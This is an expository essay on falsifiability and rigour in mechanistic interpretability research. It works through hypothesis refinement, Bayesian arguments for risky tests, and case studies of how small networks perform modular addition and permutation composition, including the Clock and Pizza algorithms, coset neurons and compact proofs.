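Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a claim by rewriting one hypothesis three times.

| Version | Hypothesis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | "Foundation" is too vague for any result to contradict it |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, networks should contain selective neurons | Such neurons could exist by chance, or exist without mattering |
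| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy | Ablating other neurons might lower it just as much |
| Strong | Ablating neurons selective for a feature, such as curves, should lower accuracy on images with that feature, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If networks rely more on selectivity spread across neurons, removing a direction that combines several of them should do more damage | How close to proportional the drop has to be |

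The weak claim that a network contains selective neurons is falsifiable, since a researcher might find none, but a researcher who finds them still knows little about how the network works. A well-known network that learned to predict text had a neuron that tracked sentiment. When another group ablated this neuron, the network could still detect and label sentiment almost as well. The claim that the neuron existed was correct, but it would have been wrong to infer that the network depended on it.

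The average version replaces "important" with "necessary" and names an experiment. The strong version also specifies on which images accuracy should drop and by how much, and it includes a rival hypothesis with its own prediction. An ablation that lowered accuracy equally on all images would be consistent with the average version but contradict the strong one.

Even the strong version has gaps. Leavitt and Morcos say it separates necessity from sufficiency, but both of its experiments remove something from the network, and neither shows that what remains would be enough to do the task. Their own objection to ablation also applies, because the experiments can't show whether the network had to learn selective neurons. Still, the rewriting makes the hypothesis much easier to refute and these gaps easier to see.

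### Falsifiability as part of the definition

Leavitt and Morcos recommend falsifiable hypotheses as good practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability part of what a mechanistic explanation is. They accept an explanation as mechanistic only if it meets four conditions:

- **Model-level:** it explains the network itself, and not the software around it, such as tools or the procedure that picks each next word.
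- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** it yields testable predictions.

By this definition, many claims in the literature are at most parts of mechanistic explanations. For example, a patching score that shows head A is involved leaves out most of the steps.

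An explanation can meet this minimum definition and still be useless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a record of every calculation a network performs on an input. The record is causal, precise and easy to check for errors, but it is as complicated as the network and predicts nothing about other inputs. They think a good explanation must also be simple, predict new phenomena, and be hard to vary, meaning that one can't easily change its details without making it fit worse.

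Lee and colleagues argue that a claim used to repair a model needs a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects from the intervention, and clear criteria for success or failure, as well as testable predictions. They think many current claims fall short. For example, intervening on a proposed feature often changes several behaviours at once, or changes the intended one on some inputs but not on similar ones. In their ratings of four families of methods, only concept bottleneck models, which base their outputs on concepts chosen by experts, get an unqualified "yes" for falsifiability. Sparse autoencoders and probing get a "maybe", and attention gets a "no". Ratings of whole methods are rather coarse, however, because one researcher can give an autoencoder feature a loose label while another predicts exactly what will happen when the feature is off.

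### The argument for specific claims

The case for specificity has three premises: specific claims rule out more possible results, passing a risky test is stronger evidence than passing an easy one, and when a specific claim fails, the failure shows where the error is.

Bayes' rule makes the point about risky tests concrete. Let $p$ be the probability of a claim before the test, $t$ the probability that it passes if true, and $f$ the probability that it passes if false. After a pass, its probability is

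$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose we make the vague claim that head A has something to do with choosing the name, and we test it by checking whether ablating the head changes the score at all. A precise claim would give a formula for how much head A raises the logit of the name it attends to, and we would test whether the formula predicts that rise on new sentences to within a small margin.

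| | Vague claim | Precise claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Chance of passing if true | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Chance of passing if false | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Probability after passing | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Probability after failing | 0.08 | 0.01 |

If the precise claim passes, its probability rises to $0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0095) \approx 0.81$. It was a quarter as likely as the vague claim before the test and is more than three times as likely after it. Passing barely raises the vague claim's probability, because that claim would probably have passed even if it were false.

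In the table, the precise claim provides a more informative test, but its added detail doesn't make it more likely to be true. It has only about a 5% chance of passing, and its expected probability after the test, averaged over passing and failing, is still 0.05. Passing would also support the vague claim. If head A follows the formula, it must have something to do with choosing the name, so if the precise claim's probability rises to 0.81, the vague claim's must be at least 0.81. Someone who cares only whether head A is involved can therefore still gain from testing the formula.

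Most of the gain comes from the 0.01, which researchers would have to estimate by measuring how often false claims pass the same test. If it were actually 0.30, a pass would raise the precise claim's probability to only about 0.12.

### Exact claims and tolerances

If more specific claims rule out more results, an exact formula rules out nearly all of them, and critics can object that it is bound to be false. Training leaves small irregularities in a network's weights, so no attention head's output will match a simple formula to the last decimal place, and refuting the formula on those grounds would teach us nothing.

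The usual reply is to state a tolerance, for example by claiming that the formula predicts the rise in the logit to within 5% on a specified set of sentences. This claim could be true, but many possible results would still refute it.

Popper faced the same problem with physical theories that scientists know to be approximations. He wanted to say that one false theory could be closer to the truth than another, and tried to define closeness by comparing their true and false consequences. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed that his definition can never rank two false theories. Popper accepted the criticism but kept the idea as an informal guide. He suggested that closeness to the truth might depend on the problem at hand.

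Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a similar view of networks. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that researchers must also choose how to measure precision. Guaranteeing a model's behaviour requires a tighter match than steering it roughly, so two researchers with different goals can reasonably choose different tolerances for the same head.

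Widening the tolerance makes both true and false claims more likely to pass, so it can leave a claim with no content. In the invented example, the precise claim lost most of its advantage when false claims passed 30% of the time. A tolerance is useful only if it is narrow enough for plausible rivals to fail, and researchers should choose it before seeing the results.

### Detail that no test reaches

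Passing a risky test supports only the parts of a claim that the test bears on. Suppose the researcher adds to the formula that head A learned to copy names before any other head in its layer did. The test on new sentences doesn't measure the order of learning, so passing it provides no evidence for this detail. If the detail has a 50% chance of being true, independent of the rest of the claim, adding it lowers the probability of the whole claim after passing the test from 0.81 to about 0.40.

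This is a good objection to detail for its own sake, and a researcher can meet it by testing each added detail or leaving it out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a criterion that works against idle detail. They score an explanation $E$ of data $x$ by

$$\log P(x \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures how complicated the explanation is, and call it hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. A detail that adds complexity without improving the fit lowers the score, so deleting it is an improvement.

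An explanation can be falsifiable even if its details are easy to replace. In one Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone visits the underworld. The myth is falsifiable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, but Australia has summer during the northern winter. Yet a storyteller could replace Demeter with another goddess and make the same prediction. The details of the modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, are harder to replace without changing what it predicts.

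They suspect that some explanations based on sparse autoencoders have the same fault as the myth. A feature may help reconstruct the activations but have little effect on the model's behaviour. Its activation is then effectively a free parameter, so a researcher could change that part of the explanation without contradicting what the model does.

### Finding the part that failed

A researcher can find that the claim that 26 heads do the Mary-and-John task is false without learning what is wrong with it. The algorithmic claim is more helpful because it assigns separate jobs to separate groups of heads. If switching off the steering heads doesn't affect the copying heads, the researcher has reason to recheck the steering step.

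This works only if each step has its own prediction. If a researcher only compares a detailed algorithm's final answers with the model's, Duhem's problem returns, because a wrong answer could come from any step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate values also match at each layer. If the values match up to layer 6 but differ at layer 7, the researcher knows where to start looking.

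Early in a project, though, nobody may know what the steps are. A researcher who has to write down an algorithm before exploring the network will probably guess badly, and may then overlook whatever doesn't fit the guess. Most of the critics would agree. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, and accept that a method may be worth using because it suggests hypotheses that other methods can test. Popper thought there was no logical route to a new theory, and that even unscientific ideas could be enlightening. Vilas and colleagues defend "mechanistic sketches", which are explanations with gaps, as long as researchers can see how to fit them into a fuller account.

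These concessions allow loose hypotheses, but they don't justify presenting them as findings. A researcher who notices in a few dozen sentences that head A attends to names can report that as an observation. Those sentences can't serve as a severe test of the claim that head A copies names, because the researcher came up with the claim by looking at them. A severe test needs new sentences and a statement of what behavior from head A on them would refute the claim.

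## An exact claim revised twice: how small networks add numbers on a circle

Some mechanistic claims include a formula for the network's output. A well-known example concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus, or divisor, of 12, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and concluded that it turns addition into rotation around a circle. They said they had fully reverse-engineered its algorithm. Other researchers have since twice revised the explanation of how the network combines the two numbers.

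### Adding angles

The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It reads two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and gives a logit to each possible answer $c$ from 0 to 112. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized those, but it only began to get the other pairs right after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. By the end of training, they argued, it was following three steps:

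1. Place each number on a circle. The number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency.
2. Add the two angles, using identities such as $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$.
3. Compare the result with every candidate answer, giving $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

The right answer scores 1, but wrong answers can come very close. With $k = 1$, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network therefore runs the procedure at several frequencies and adds up the scores. Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so only the right answer scores highly at every frequency.

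Nanda and colleagues found that the network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in a table of 1.4 million logits, with the five weights as the only fitted numbers. Interventions also supported this finding. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, while removing every frequency except those five improved it. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the five frequencies halved the network's error on the task, and removing those ten directions made it do worse than guessing.

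The second step had much less support. It requires the network to multiply $\cos wa$ by $\cos wb$, but each neuron in this network only adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero (ReLU). Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP's output contained $\cos(w(a+b))$, and placed the multiplication somewhere in the attention and MLP layers.

### Averaging points

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had every attention weight fixed at the same value, so its attention could do little more than add the two numbers' vectors together. Both learned the task perfectly. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the ordinary network ran what they called the Clock, the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had described, and that the constant-attention network ran a different algorithm,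 which they called the Pizza.

The Pizza also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, then takes the midpoint between them, which lies inside the circle. Suppose the circle is a 12-hour clock face. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is near the rim, where the hour hand points at 6:30. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is near the centre, in the direction of 12:30. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre, as does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1. Each answer has a different line. Doubling the midpoint's angle, measured in hours, also gives the answer, since twice 6.5 is 13, or 1 o'clock, and twice 0.5 is 1.

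The distance of the midpoint from the centre is $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, and the Pizza's score for an answer contains this as an extra factor:

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

For the right answer the second cosine is 1, so the two algorithms make different predictions about how strongly the network should favour it:

| Sum | Right answer | Clock's score | Pizza's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
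| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza fails completely when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, so the network can't distinguish the two sums. With a modulus of 59, no two points are exactly opposite. A pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another, so several circles together can still give the right answer.

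Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas by keeping one circle of the constant-attention network and discarding the rest of its embedding, the table of vectors that represent the numbers. The Pizza's formula explained about 99% of the variance in the resulting logits, and the Clock's explained about 75%. With a single circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of $a-b$, as the Pizza's formula predicts.

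They also devised two measures to sort networks automatically. Distance irrelevance is close to 0 if the logit for the right answer depends only on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are, and close to 1 if the distance makes no difference. It was 0.17 in the constant-attention network and 0.85 in the ordinary one. Gradient symmetry compares how the logits respond to small changes in the vector for $a$ and in the vector for $b$. The responses should be the same if the network averages the vectors, but if it multiplies them, the effect of changing $a$ depends on $b$. Gradient symmetry was 99.37% in the constant-attention network and 33.36% in the ordinary one.

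The high symmetry score is weak evidence for the Pizza specifically. Constant attention passes on little except the sum of the two vectors, so the score would have been close to 100% almost regardless of what the later layers did with that sum. The 99% fit came from a much stricter test, which a network that processed the sum differently could easily have failed.

Zhong and colleagues built networks partway between the two kinds and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as they let attention vary more. Width also mattered, since wider networks switched only when attention varied more. At a width of 1,024, they eventually found a network with fully ordinary attention that counted as a Pizza by their measures. They also saw Pizza-like patterns that appeared early in the training of an ordinary network and later faded. The first revision therefore narrowed the original claim. Small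 transformers could add by the Clock, but whether they did depended on their design.

### How neurons double an angle

The account of the Pizza also didn't explain how the network doubles the midpoint's angle, a step the algorithm requires. Zhong and colleagues had run the MLP in the main networks on all the inputs and established that it does the doubling. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how it does so in constant-attention networks.

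They found that each neuron responds mostly to one frequency, and that two angles describe what it does. The input phase determines which midpoints activate the neuron most, and the output phase determines which answers it promotes most. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. On the clock face, a neuron that is most active for midpoints at 6:30 would most strongly promote the answer 1.

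A single neuron is a poor guide, because it is active for midpoints anywhere in half the circle. But the phases of the neurons are spread fairly evenly around the circle, and their errors mostly cancel. With infinitely many neurons, the total would be an integral over the input phase $\phi$:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

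The right-hand side is the score the network needs, apart from the factor for the distance between $a$ and $b$, which is the same for every neuron. A real network has a few hundred neurons, and each contributes roughly a thin rectangle under the curve. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the sum of the rectangles differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. They could also use the weights to guarantee a maximum error without running the network on every input, but this limit was much looser, at 48% to 70%.

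The account holds for many networks, but not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different seeds. In 100 of them, each neuron's main frequency was the same in its input and output, and in 78 of those, phase doubling was clear at every important frequency. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, later found the same doubling in networks without attention that add modulo 23. They describe the cancelling of errors as a majority vote among neurons.

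Yip and colleagues also noticed something awkward for the Pizza. When they fitted the formulas to the complete logits of their constant-attention network, the Clock's formula did better, explaining 98% of the variance against 86% for the Pizza's. The cause was a weaker second frequency in each neuron, at twice the main one. It adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

For 1 and 7 on the clock face, the factor $-\cos(w(a-b))$ equals 1, so the extra term supports the right answer where the Pizza gives it no support. For 6 and 7 the factor is −0.87, so the extra term reduces the Pizza's strong support. The total therefore varies less with the distance between the two numbers and looks more like the Clock.

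One of the original arguments for the Clock was that Nanda and colleagues had found the Clock's formula explained 95% of the variance in their network's logits. But the same formula explained even more of the variance in a network that averages. This weakens the argument, because a good fit to the complete output can't show which algorithm produced it.

### The same disc in both networks

The second revision started with the neurons. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked at the total that each neuron computes before ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the first layer, whether attention was constant or ordinary, this was nearly always close to

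$$\cos(wa + \phi_a) + \cos(wb + \phi_b).$$

They call a neuron of this form a simple neuron. It adds a wave that depends on $a$ to one that depends on $b$, with no multiplication. Replacing the first-layer neurons with the fitted waves left networks with perfect accuracy across a wide range of training settings. Nanda and colleagues needed products of sines and cosines to describe the neurons in their network, but the two sets of measurements are compatible because Nanda and colleagues fitted the values after ReLU, which can itself create such products.

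McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine any number from 1 to 12. On a clock, a wave that repeats every three hours has the same value at 1, 4, 7 and 10, and a wave that repeats every four hours has the same value at 1, 5 and 9. Only 1 is in both sets. A prime modulus such as 59 has no such exact repeats, so each frequency picks out a set of nearly equivalent answers, and the network combines the sets to isolate one.

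The comparison with the theorem is less informative than it sounds. The paper's result about nearly equivalent answers holds for any neuron that computes a wave, as stated in its proof. The abstract algorithm is also general enough that either the Clock or the Pizza could implement it, so it doesn't show that the two are the same.

But McCracken and colleagues also made a riskier prediction, that the number of frequencies would grow only logarithmically with the modulus. The prediction held for transformers with moduli up to 4,013. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a summary of this line of work, reports nearly identical growth with constant and ordinary attention.

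Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, made the direct case against the distinction. They considered all the simple neurons that share a frequency and asked what shape their values form when $a$ and $b$ range over every pair. If a neuron's two phases are equal, its value is

$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi.$$

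Every neuron in the group is then a mixture of the same two numbers, $\cos wa + \cos wb$ and $\sin wa + \sin wb$. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and plotting them for all pairs fills a disc. If the two phases are independent, the group instead encodes the positions of $a$ and $b$ separately, which takes four numbers and gives a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The Clock would put all pairs with the same sum at one point on a circle, which is impossible in either case.

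The theorem assumes that the neurons are simple, that the two phases follow the same probability distribution, and that the phases are spread over a range of values. The first assumption alone excludes the Clock, because a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$ can't contain the product that the Clock needs. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks meet this assumption.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a Clock and a Pizza. In a group of first-layer neurons from each, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance, and both plots showed the same disc. They also trained 703 networks of each design. With either kind of attention, most neurons were most active when $a$ and $b$ were close together on the circle, as equal phases imply. For comparison, they trained networks that receive the two vectors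 side by side. These formed the torus, which shows that the method can detect a different shape when there is one. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

### What is left of the distinction

The evidence that both kinds of network start from a disc is strong, but the networks still differ in some ways. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the two older measures on their own networks, the results for the two kinds of attention overlapped, and neither measure could always separate them. But gradient symmetry differed considerably. On a scale where identical distributions score 0, the gap between constant and ordinary attention was 0.78, compared with 1.35 between the two most different designs. The paper describes the 0.78 gap as small in the text but labels it "very strong" in a table.

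The gap may come from a few first-layer neurons that appear only with ordinary attention. Besides the two simple waves, these neurons contain a wave in $a+b$, which the Clock requires. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret this as attention acting as a weak extra source of multiplication. On this view, ordinary attention moves a network slightly towards the Clock without making the Clock its main algorithm.

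The conclusion is also narrower than "in practice" suggests. All their experiments used a modulus of 59, so they did not include the network that Nanda and colleagues had analyzed, which adds modulo 113. They also trained their 703 networks of each design with different settings from those Zhong and colleagues used. The result probably extends further, because McCracken and colleagues found simple neurons over a much wider range of settings, but someone could check the original network directly.

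Papers from 2026 have not all adopted the new account. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the original network as using the Clock, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) calls the algorithm for modular addition "fully reverse-engineered". But He et al. say that earlier work had not fully explained how the waves combine into an answer. Their networks have no attention, so their results don't directly show whether ordinary attention produces a Clock.

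### Which parts of the claim held up

The original claim had several parts, and they have fared differently:

| Part of the 2023 account | What later work found |
|---|---|
| The network places numbers on circles | Confirmed in every later analysis of networks with learned embeddings |
| It uses only a few frequencies | Holds for networks with learned embeddings, but not for all simpler designs |
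| The logits follow $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ | A good fit overall, though one circle alone can have an extra factor for distance |
| The network multiplies sines and cosines to add the angles | The first layer mostly adds the two points, and later steps double the angle |

Zhong and colleagues found clean circles in only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and saw lines and more complicated curves in the rest. McCracken and colleagues traced such apparent exceptions to the plotting method, which can pair a wave of one frequency with a wave of another. Each frequency still has its own circle, so the odd shapes are not evidence of additional algorithms.

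The claim about frequencies had to be limited to certain architectures. The networks that He and colleagues studied have one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, and use all 11 frequencies available for a modulus of 23. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a learned embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number of frequencies, but they don't know why.

Nanda and colleagues had most directly tested the parts of their claim that survived, by reading the circles off the weights and measuring the effect of removing frequencies. They had inferred the multiplication from the MLP's inputs and outputs. Both their algorithm and the Pizza algorithm predict circles at the start and $\cos(w(a+b))$ near the end, so none of this evidence could distinguish them.

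The formula still made the mistake easier to find. Because the original claim gave an exact score for every answer, Zhong and colleagues could write down a rival formula that differed by one factor and calculate which pairs of numbers would distinguish the two. A looser claim, that the network represents numbers periodically, would not have needed either revision, but researchers could not have used it to work out which pairs to test.

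The surviving parts of the claim also hold in one large language model, but without the rest. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, answers questions about days, months and hours. The model also represents numbers as waves of several periods, and 28 neurons produce much of this representation. But it first computes an ordinary base-10 sum, then converts the result to a cycle of 7, 12 or 24. The paper warns against assuming that other language models use the same two steps.

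## Two explanations of one network, and proof as a referee

Two papers on a task closely related to modular addition explained the same kind of network in incompatible ways. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine permutations (rearrangements of a fixed number of items) and concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same task and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. Both papers passed peer review at ICML, and both included experiments that removed or altered parts of the network.

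Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs of them. The network takes a left and a right permutation and outputs a logit for each of the 120 possible results of applying the right one and then the left. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the left permutation to a number that depends on the right one, and replaces a negative total with zero (ReLU).

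### Cosets and representations with three cards

Suppose three cards lie in the order ABC. Swapping the cards in the first two places gives BAC, and then swapping those in the last two gives BCA. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB, so the order of permutations matters, unlike the order of numbers in a sum.

A subgroup is a set of permutations whose combinations all stay within the set. For example, "do nothing" and "swap the first two places" form a subgroup, and both leave the last card where it is. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same extra permutation gives a coset. If we start with ABC and follow each of the two members with a swap of the last two places, we get ACB and BCA. Both have C in the middle, so if we know a permutation is in this coset, we know where it moved the last card. If we make the extra swap first instead, we get ACB and CAB. Both end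 in B, so if we know a permutation is in this second kind of coset, we know which card ended up last.

A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to every permutation $a$, so that multiplying matrices matches combining permutations:

$$\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab).$$

For three cards, we can label the corners of an equilateral triangle A, B and C. Each permutation is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, and a 2×2 matrix describes it. The sign is a simpler representation that uses a single number. It is 1 for even permutations, which consist of an even number of swaps, and −1 for odd ones. For five cards, the counterpart of the triangle is the "standard" representation, which uses 4×4 matrices.

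The trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. In the triangle example, it is 2 for doing nothing, 0 for a reflection and −1 for a rotation. Doing nothing always has the largest trace, which gives a way to recognize the right answer.

### The case for matrix multiplication

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network follows three steps:

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ for the two inputs.
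2. Multiply them in the layer of neurons to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each candidate answer $c$ by the trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$. If $c$ is right, $abc^{-1}$ does nothing, so the score is as high as possible.

The Clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. The first piece of evidence for the general version came from comparing the main network's logits with the predicted traces. The sign and standard representations together explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

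Their second piece of evidence came from the input tables, which hold a vector for each permutation. These vectors could have varied in up to 120 directions but used only 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4×4 matrix. Third, they could read the entries of $\rho(ab)$ almost exactly from the neurons' activations. Finally, they removed the directions that carry the standard $\rho(ab)$. The network's loss, a measure of error that is near zero for confident right answers, rose from $2.38 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55. A network that assigned equal probability to all 120 answers would have a loss of 4.79. Removing only the directions for $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ made no difference.

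This is good evidence that the neurons' output contains $\rho(ab)$ and that the network relies on it. But any method of combining permutations must produce information about $ab$ somewhere. The paper worked out how neurons could multiply the matrices for the sign, which are single numbers, but did not establish how they would multiply 4×4 matrices. The early account of modular addition had the same gap.

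### The case for cosets

Stander and colleagues looked at the numbers each neuron adds up before ReLU. These numbers took only a few distinct values, and permutations in the same coset of some subgroup shared a value. The group of permutations of five items has just 156 subgroups, so they could test every one on every neuron. Removing the neurons that didn't fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 trained networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

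The simplest case is a neuron that tracks whether permutations are even or odd. Its left value is the sign of the left permutation, and its right value is minus the sign of the right one:

| Left | Right | Sum of values | After ReLU | Combined permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |

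If the neuron is active, the combined permutation must be odd. If it is inactive, the permutation could be even or odd, because ReLU turns the −2 in the last row into 0. A second neuron with both values reversed is active only for that row, so the two neurons together determine whether the permutation is even or odd.

Other neurons track single items similarly. For example, a neuron's right value might depend on where the right permutation moves the item in place 5, and its left value on which place's item the left permutation moves to place 1. Each value is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the two cancel if those places are the same. An active neuron therefore rules out every answer that moves the item in place 5 to place 1. There are 25 combinations of starting and finishing place, and together they identify the permutation.

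Stander and colleagues examined the four findings behind the rival account and argued that two of them fit both accounts. A network that counts the cosets shared by $ab$ and $c$ would also produce logits that correlate with the traces, and removing the relevant directions would damage it too. They could not replicate the other two findings. Apart from the sign, they found no matrices stored in the input tables and no matrix multiplication in the neurons.

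They also pointed to results that the matrix multiplication explanation did not predict. Neurons that tracked the same coset had similar effects on the logits, with an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons that tracked different cosets of related subgroups, the average was −0.2%, even though these neurons often shared a representation. This difference would be odd if the representation were the network's real unit.

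### The same interventions without any cosets

Stander and colleagues tested their account further by altering the 128 trained networks, and all the results matched their predictions. Swapping the left and right input tables should ruin performance, because the tables record different kinds of coset. Flipping the sign of one table should stop the values from cancelling, but flipping both should do no harm. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, since it would turn the −2 in the last row above into a 2.

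Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this task has no subgroups except the trivial ones (zero alone, and all 53 numbers), so the networks can't be using the coset algorithm. The pattern was the same:

| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations | Loss, permutations | Accuracy, modulo 53 | Loss, modulo 53 |
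|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap the input tables | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Flip the sign of one table | 0% | about 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Flip the signs of both | 100% | $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | $3.69 \times 10^{-13}$ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |

Wu and colleagues give a more general explanation for the last row, which had looked like the most distinctive evidence for cosets. ReLU of $x$ equals $(x + |x|)/2$. In these networks the $x/2$ parts cancel when the neurons' contributions are summed, so replacing ReLU with $|x|$ roughly doubles the logits. A network that already gives the right answers then gives them with more confidence, and its loss falls sharply.

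The interventions were therefore not severe tests of the coset account, since networks to which it can't apply also pass them. The opposite results could have refuted the account. But until Wu and colleagues ran the interventions on a network without cosets, nobody could tell how strongly a pass supported it.

### Structure that both papers missed

Wu and colleagues found that both papers had described the individual neurons correctly. Each neuron's values come from a single representation and are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that values with both properties must have a particular form, and used that form to work out how the neurons combine.

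The account starts with a set of points that the representation's matrices only move onto one another, as the rotations and reflections of a triangle move corners onto corners. They call this a $\rho$-set. The standard representation for five items has a $\rho$-set of five points, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron belongs to a pair of these points, $b$ and $b'$. If $x$ and $y$ are the left and right permutations, it adds

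$$-\,b^\top \rho(z)\, b' \;\mathrm{ReLU}\left[b^\top \rho(x)\, a - a^\top \rho(y)\, b'\right]$$

to the logit for answer $z$, up to a constant. Here $a$ is a direction that all the neurons in the group share. The expression inside ReLU is zero if the combined permutation moves $b'$ onto $b$. If it is positive, the combined permutation does something else with $b'$, and the neuron lowers the logit of every answer that would move $b'$ onto $b$.

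This resembles the coset account, but the formula specifies the left and right values and their effects on the logits, which that account left open. Many choices of these values would cancel in the right cases, but a bad choice would nearly cancel in wrong cases too. The formula also requires neurons for all 25 pairs of points. When they are all present, the logit for $z$ depends only on how $z$ differs from the right answer, so the network treats every pair of inputs alike.

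The new account also explains a puzzle in the earlier data. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn the standard representation much more often than a related one that also uses 4×4 matrices. The related one's smallest $\rho$-set has ten points, so it needs 100 neurons instead of 25. When all the representations for five items are ranked by how often networks learn them, the ranking matches the sizes of their smallest $\rho$-sets rather than the sizes of their matrices.

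### What a verifier does

Wu and colleagues still needed to show that their explanation was better than earlier ones, and interventions had just turned out to be an unreliable way to judge this. They used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which turns an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy.

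You can always prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input and counting the right answers. This requires no understanding of the network, and someone who does understand it should be able to skip most of the work. Gross and colleagues tested this idea on 151 one-layer transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention head, which gives every number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to.

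| Method of proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Also use the way attention grows with the number | 70.2% | About 2 million |

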